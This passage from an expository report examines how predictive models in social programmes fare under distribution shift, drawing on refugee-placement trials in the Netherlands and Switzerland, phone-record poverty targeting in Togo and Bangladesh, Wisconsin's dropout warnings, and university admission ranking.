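| Real data | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker proxy | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
| More shift | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

On the real data, the hybrid's squared error was 25% lower than the standard predictor's and 20% lower than the proxy's. Its typical error was still 8.7 percentage points, which is large given that the average person worked 14.26% of the time.

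The next step was to assign families to regions using each set of predictions, within the regions' capacities. The hybrid gave the largest estimated gain over the 14.26% that people achieved under the actual placements, closely followed by the proxy predictor and then the standard predictor. These gains were a few percentage points at most. With a weaker proxy, the proxy predictor's gain fell sharply, while the hybrid's fell less and stayed above the standard predictor's. With more shift, the proxy predictor did slightly better than the hybrid despite its larger squared error, but the difference was not statistically significant. With both a weaker proxy and more shift, all three did about equally well.

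Nobody knows how these people would have fared in other regions, so the researchers estimated it with a reference model trained on all the data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. An algorithm that picks the placement with the best predicted outcome tends to pick placements whose predictions are too high, and evaluating them with a similar model does not correct the error. In the paper's simulation of refugee placement, no method could beat random assignment, yet this kind of evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. In the Dutch test, the reference model also shared more training records with the proxy and the hybrid than with the standard predictor, which may have inflated the estimated gains for those two.

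Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, respond to this criticism with American data. One of their methods counts only refugees whom the agency sent where the algorithm would have sent them, and weights them much as the earlier correction for selective labels does. In the data from the team's original 2018 study, 33.7% of refugees found work. The method estimated that the algorithm would have raised this by 14.2 percentage points, close to the model's estimate of 13.2, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.4 to 28.8. For a second data set covering 2016, it estimated a gain of 4.3 points instead of the model's 8.4, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. The American gains were therefore probably real, but past records cannot establish their size.

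### The Swiss trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of GeoMatch in Switzerland between January 2020 and June 2023. The trial randomly assigned 2,000 cases (each a person or a family) to two groups. Placement officers saw the canton that GeoMatch recommended for cases in one group, and a canton drawn at random from the available places for cases in the other. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which group a case was in, and officers followed about 97% of the recommendations. Both groups had the same quotas for each canton and group of origin, so GeoMatch could not do better just by sending more people to cantons with more jobs.

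In the control group, adults worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. GeoMatch raised this as follows:

| Year of placement | Gain in share of months worked (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 2.7 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| 2022–2023 | 3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

Three years after placement, the individual employment rate was 4.6 percentage points higher than in the control group. The 2018 study had used past Swiss records to predict a gain of 11 percentage points, but its prediction did not include the quotas by origin that ruled out many good matches in the trial.

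For people placed in 2020 or 2021, Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues detected no effect, and GeoMatch's ranking of its top cantons had almost no relation to who found work. The pandemic is a plausible explanation. GeoMatch used the standard predictor, which was trained on people who arrived before the pandemic, and many refugees find their first job in hotels and restaurants, which had closed or stopped hiring. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison between periods in advance, and the comparison's p-value was 0.039 with adjustment for refugees' characteristics and 0.070 without.

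### Reversals and trends

The hybrid might have helped people placed in 2021, because first-year results from 2020 would have reflected the change in the labour market. For those placed in 2022, the same results could have been misleading, since conditions were returning to normal. The trial did not test this. A shock that reverses violates the theory's first assumption, because the second change is predictable from the first. Suppose the pass rate in the scholarship example falls from 50% to 30% in the recent cohort and then recovers. The hybrid predicts that 38% of new applicants will graduate, while the standard predictor correctly gives 50%. Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler say the standard predictor may be better in a pandemic.

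Steady drift also violates the assumption. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% and then to 70%, the true graduation rate among new applicants is 62%. The standard predictor gives 50% and the hybrid 56%. The proxy comes closest, at 60%, but only because it exaggerates the change. According to the paper, a model can allow for trends by including time in X. But predicting next year then requires extrapolation, and boosted trees cannot continue a trend beyond the years in their training data. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead lets each period's shock depend on earlier ones. An annual programme may have too few rounds to estimate that dependence.

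### Looking for random shifts in the data

An analyst can check whether two pools differ in the way the theory predicts. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) does this with data from stores. For a social programme, the analyst would compare the pools on many averages, such as family size or the share with piped water, and divide each difference by its sampling error. Without any shift, the results follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, and many small random shocks make the curve wider. A few very large differences among many small ones would suggest a shift with a specific cause, which *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) calls a sparse shift.

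If the variance is 4, for example, random change contributes three times as much as sampling error. One pair of pools can therefore give an estimate of the strength of the shift, whereas the earlier method based on the largest past change needed 20 annual rounds for 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that shocks of similar strength affect everything, including outcomes nobody has observed yet. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies similar reasoning to studies repeated at many sites, and attributes conditional shift to random changes in unrecorded traits. If those traits change about as much as the recorded ones, the visible change in X indicates the size of the hidden change. This check would also miss a loss of remittances.

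Planners often know one cause of change but not the rest. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) therefore multiplies an ordinary density ratio for chosen characteristics by a random factor for everything else. A planner who opens rural offices could use the density ratio to account for the new share of rural applicants, and the random factor for the many small changes she cannot list.

### What each approach promises

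A worst-case method limits the expected loss for every pool in its uncertainty set, whereas the random model gives an average over the years that might have happened and sets no limit for any single year. In the scholarship example the hybrid's typical error is 9.1 points, so if shocks roughly follow a normal distribution, the error will exceed 18 points about one year in twenty. A fund that makes awards every year for decades can plan around an average, but a ministry that fits one formula and uses it for five years has less chance for good and bad years to average out.

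Under the random model, the analyst can choose the hybrid without knowing how strong the shift is, because the hybrid ranks above the other two whatever the value of κ, unless the shocks are very large. DRO, by contrast, requires someone to choose a radius. But DRO can work with old records alone, while the hybrid needs early outcomes from a recent cohort, such as first-year marks or a short follow-up survey. The error formula also averages over all applicants, so a programme could reduce its average error with the hybrid and still do badly for rural families.

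## What working programmes show

Few programmes have run a trial like the Swiss one. Most evidence on models in use comes from surveys of the people they scored, from outcomes recorded years later, or from an experiment on one step of the process. The programmes described here relied on ordinary training, and those that lasted dealt with change by retraining their models or revising their formulas.

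### Phone records in Togo

Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, when lockdowns stopped many people from working. The government had no registry of poor households, and its last census was in 2011. At first it paid people around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation. To reach poorer rural areas, it used wealth estimates based on satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. It then used phone records to choose people within those cantons. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues evaluate this expansion, which they helped design, in *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance* (2021).

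The training data came from a phone survey in September 2020, just before the expansion. The researchers matched people's answers to records of how they used their phones, then trained a model to predict poverty from those records. A phone interview was too short to measure consumption, so Y was the result of a proxy means test that captures about 48% of the variation in consumption. The evaluation also used this test as its measure of poverty, so its error rates show how often the phone model's predictions differed from those of another imperfect model.

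The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The table shows the share of the poorest 29% that each method would have missed in the actual rural programme and in a simulated national one. The figures for random choice follow from the programme's size.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Other methods open to the government | 59% to 78% | 48% to 76% |
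| Random choice | 71% | 71% |

Selecting people by phone records reduced these exclusion errors by 4% to 21% compared with the geographic options the government had considered, which would have paid everyone in the poorest districts or cantons. In the national simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better than using phone records. A recent and complete registry would have done better still, but Togo did not have one.

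People without access to a phone could not receive Novissi, because the money arrived through the phone. The survey could not reach them either, so they are missing from the training data and from the 53%, and overlap fails for them.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues also tested the method with old data. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months out of date, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10% to 14%. If that is a proportional fall from 47%, the share fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. That would be a faster decline than the 1.7 points a year for proxy means tests, and would cancel most of the advantage over geographic targeting. The test did not identify the cause, but people's circumstances may have changed, or the phone habits that indicate poverty may have, and the pandemic began during those 18 months. The national simulation used a different survey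 and a different measure of poverty, so it does not show how the rural model would have worked elsewhere.

### Phones, formulas and neighbours in Bangladesh

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares phone records with a proxy means test and with community nomination, in which neighbours decide together who is poorest. The study took place in three sub-districts of southern Bangladesh, where a programme run with the charity GiveDirectly paid 22,000 households about $300 each in 2023.

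In March, interviewers measured the consumption of 5,006 households. The country's four mobile operators supplied records from March to July for households that consented, and the researchers used these records to calculate 1,578 statistics for each phone number. In November, groups of 12 to 25 residents met in each of 180 neighbourhoods and chose the poorest 20%, who then received a small payment.

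The proxy means test identified households with low consumption much more accurately than phone records did, and phone records were more accurate than the community meetings. The test had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same survey they used to judge it, though on different households, and did not have to leave out questions that applicants might answer falsely. The meetings took place eight months after the consumption survey, so some of their apparent mistakes may reflect real changes in who was poor. Neighbours may also have had a different idea of need, since they were more likely to choose widows and widowers.

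Programmes have to weigh accuracy against cost. In one invented example, a programme must screen 100,000 households and pay $200 to each one it selects. Screening costs $13 per household with visits and $1 with phone records. Suppose that 60% of payments reach poor households with visits and 50% with phone records, whatever the programme's size.

| Total budget | Poor households paid after visits | Poor households paid after phone screening |
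|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 2,100 | 4,750 |
| $10 million | 26,100 | 24,750 |

Visits use up nearly two thirds of the small budget. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues found the same pattern in Bangladesh and in national data from Togo. Using programme budgets from around the world, they estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

The analysis in Togo measured consumption only once and did not study how accuracy changes over time. It therefore tests whether the comparison between methods holds in a second country, but not whether any of the models stays accurate for a new pool of applicants. If phone models become outdated as quickly as the Novissi results suggest, a programme would need frequent new surveys to retrain them, which would reduce their cost advantage.

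### Revising formulas in Georgia and Colombia

Countries with permanent programmes have more time to revise their models. According to *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, Georgia checks the performance of its main anti-poverty programme every year against a new household survey. The programme began in 2006, and Georgia revised the scoring formula in 2010, 2015 and 2020.

Colombia revises its formula each time interviewers carry out a new round of household visits for its social registry, SISBEN. The first version used one national model, and the second used separate regressions for urban and rural areas. The third had one regression for 14 cities, one for other urban areas and one for the countryside. The fourth uses machine learning, with separate models by department and by urban or rural area. The new visits also replace old household records, which do more damage than an old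 formula.

The handbook recommends a test for deciding whether a formula needs revision. The analyst fits the old formula again to a new survey and checks two things:

- whether the weights have changed, which would indicate a conditional shift;
- whether the households' characteristics have changed, which would indicate a covariate shift.

If only the weights have changed, the handbook advises keeping the same questions and using the new weights. If the characteristics have changed, it advises considering new questions as well. A covariate shift does not make a correct formula wrong, but it can make a question much less useful even when its weight stays the same. For example, if owning a mobile phone always goes with the same rise in consumption, phone ownership accounts for only a fifth as much variation in consumption when 95% of households own one as when half do.

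A statistical test can also detect changes too small to matter, especially in a large survey. The Palestinian Authority asked how much a revision would improve targeting. It had built its formula on a 2007 survey. When 2009 data became available, it judged the gain too small to justify an update and worked on delivering payments instead. Revisions have drawbacks besides the cost of the survey, because new weights take benefits away from some families and new questions require new forms, software and training.

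A revised formula may also rely on old data when it is introduced. The surveys behind Tanzania's three revisions were already five, four and two years old. These histories describe how governments respond to change, but they include no comparison with a robustly trained formula that stayed in place.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Retraining was even more frequent in Wisconsin, where the state education department introduced a Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. At the start of each school year, the system predicted whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 characteristics, including attendance, test scores and family income, and labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. School staff could log in to see the results. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated the system with nearly a decade of records in *Difficult Lessons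 on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023).

Each year, the department used ordinary training to fit new models to the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. Outcomes take years to arrive, so the model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from pupils who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The hybrid predictor is designed to shorten this kind of delay.

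Perdomo and colleagues compared the predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils in four eighth-grade cohorts. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. A random graduate had a better score than a random non-graduate 80% of the time, whereas an early study of the system had reported 86%. Perdomo and colleagues also reached 86% with a new model that used the same characteristics but was trained and tested on these four cohorts. Part of the gap may therefore come from the age of the original training data, though the algorithms also differed. The published accuracy combines all years and schools, so readers cannot tell from it whether the system was equally reliable in each.

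The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating. An equal error for everyone would not have changed the ranking, but the error differed by race. Among pupils whose true chance was 80%, white pupils had scores of about 35% and non-white pupils about 60%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils at equal risk.

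To estimate how the risk labels affected graduation, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between labels, who were nearly alike except for the label. A high-risk label rather than a moderate one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A moderate-risk label rather than a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). The labels may have helped a good deal or not at all, and the estimates apply only to pupils near a cut-off. Perdomo and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of another warning system in 73 Midwestern schools, which found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

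An accurate warning can help only if the school does something useful with it. About two thirds of Wisconsin's districts logged in to the warning system at least once a year, but the programme had two problems that a more robust model would not have fixed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what the schools did.

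Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all characteristics and another only on facts about the school and district, such as average test scores and local income. Among the 11% of pupils that each model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time for the full model and 68% for the school and district model. If help raises any such pupil's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, both lists would yield 220 extra graduates in a test set of 40,000 pupils.

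This conclusion depends on how the help works. If it instead enabled one in eight of the pupils who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, the individual list would yield about 215 extra graduates and the school-based list 176. School-based targeting also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools, but it is cheaper and can guide remedies such as smaller classes, which individual scores cannot. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-based targeting offers a much more actionable way to improve graduation.

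Perdomo and colleagues' argument relies on Wisconsin's segregation, which makes pupils within a school very similar. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. They warn against applying the result to a place like New York City. They split their data by pupil rather than by year, so they did not test whether school-level predictions last longer than individual ones.

### A college that ranks its applications

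A selective American university once used SAT results to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools. Staff read every application but began with the top pool. In *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests*, Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims (2023) built a model to sort applications instead. They trained it on 80% of 13,248 applications from 2019–20 and tested it on the rest. The model's top pool contained 91.9% of admitted applicants, compared with 82.5% for an SAT-based pool of the same size.

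Both sets of applications came from the same year, when test scores were still compulsory. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims warn that the result may not hold once tests are optional, and suggest reweighting the old applications to match the new pool. Removing the scores as an input made little difference, since adding them back raised the figure only to 92.6%. The change in who applied probably mattered more. Regular applications in the researchers' data rose from 11,740 in 2019–20 to 19,545 two years later, and the admission rate fell from 9.4% to 5.4%, although the two samples may not be defined identically.

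Another rule change, the US Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, affected the inputs more. In the 2019–20 data, removing race, sex and other social characteristics lowered the share of admitted students in the top pool from 91.9% to 87.1%, and the share of that pool from under-represented minorities from 22.9% to 14.6%. Lee, Harvey and colleagues studied the removal of race alone in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*. According to a later paper from the same university, they found that it made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully raising its academic merit, and made results more arbitrary for most applicants.

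Reweighting cannot solve this problem because the old decisions came from officers who could consider race. A model retrained on those decisions without race as an input still learns to predict choices made under the old rule. If officers now choose differently among applicants with the same grades and activities, P(Y|X) has changed, and measuring that change requires data on new decisions.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues tested two versions of the model in the 2022 admissions round. They trained one on applications from 2020–21 and the other on applications from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On regular 2020–21 applications held out from training, the versions ranked a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one 87% and 88% of the time. On early applications from 2021–22, the figures were 81% and 82%. Accuracy was lower in the later pool, but early applicants also differ from regular ones,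 so the passage of time may not be the cause.

The two versions gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random for each applicant. Some of the disagreement came from differences between the two training years and some from ordinary sampling variation, but the experiment did not separate these two sources.

Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 1.1. The researchers conclude that officers were largely insensitive to the choice of model. But the interval includes an effect of one percentage point, which would be substantial because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted. Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have ignored modest differences because they knew it was rough. Either response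 would protect applicants from some of the model's errors, but would also reduce the benefit of making the model more robust. In the Swiss trial, by contrast, officers followed nearly all recommendations, so the model's quality directly affected where people went.

### Applicants who respond to the rule

Using a model to select applicants can also change the applicant pool. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that people may alter attributes that are correlated with the outcome but do not cause it. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues raise this concern about a simpler rule they considered for Togo, which would have paid the people who spent least on calls and texts. If a programme used such a rule repeatedly, people could qualify by spending less.

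Suppose 1,000 people apply for 500 grants. Half of the applicants spend little on their phones, and 300 of these are poor. Of the 500 who spend more, 100 are poor. When the programme announces that it will pay low spenders, half of the high spenders cut back, whether or not they are poor.

| | Low spenders | Of whom poor | Share poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 500 | 300 | 60% |
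| After the announcement | 750 | 350 | 47% |

Nobody's poverty status has changed, but people with the same phone record are now less likely to be poor. This is a conditional shift, even though the mix of phone records has changed too. If the programme draws its 500 recipients at random from the low spenders, about 233 will be poor instead of 300. An analyst who assumed a covariate shift would give low spenders a weight of 1.5 and high spenders 0.5, and would estimate that 50% of the new pool is poor, when the true figure is still 40%.

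Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied how people change their behaviour in response to a decision rule in a field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They used a smartphone app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them according to that use. By varying which behaviour earned money, they estimated how hard each behaviour was to change. When people knew how the decision rule worked, rules that took this difficulty into account performed better than ordinary ones.

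The idea is easiest to see with one behaviour, x. Suppose a rule pays b for each unit of x, and that changing x by an amount d costs a person c·d²/2. The best choice is d = b/c, so people change more when the reward is high and the cost is low. Instead of fitting the rule to past behaviour, the analyst fits it to the behaviour that the rule itself would produce:

choose a and b to minimise Σ (yᵢ − a − b · (xᵢ + b/cᵢ))²

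If changing x is equally hard for everyone, everyone's x moves by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. A programme with a fixed number of places is harmed when some people can change x more easily than others, for example if better-off people can easily buy a second phone. The method then tends to put less weight on behaviours that some people can change easily, even if those behaviours predicted poverty well in the original survey.

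A rule that anticipates how applicants will change their records protects against a more specific shift than a Wasserstein ball does, because applicants make changes to help themselves, not to do the programme the most harm. To build such a rule, the analyst needs to know what each change would cost applicants. Ordinary retraining does not require those costs, but it uses data that reflect how applicants responded to the previous rule, and they can respond again once they learn the new one. Björkegren and his co-authors estimated the costs of changing phone habits, so a programme that scores housing or jobs would have to measure its own.
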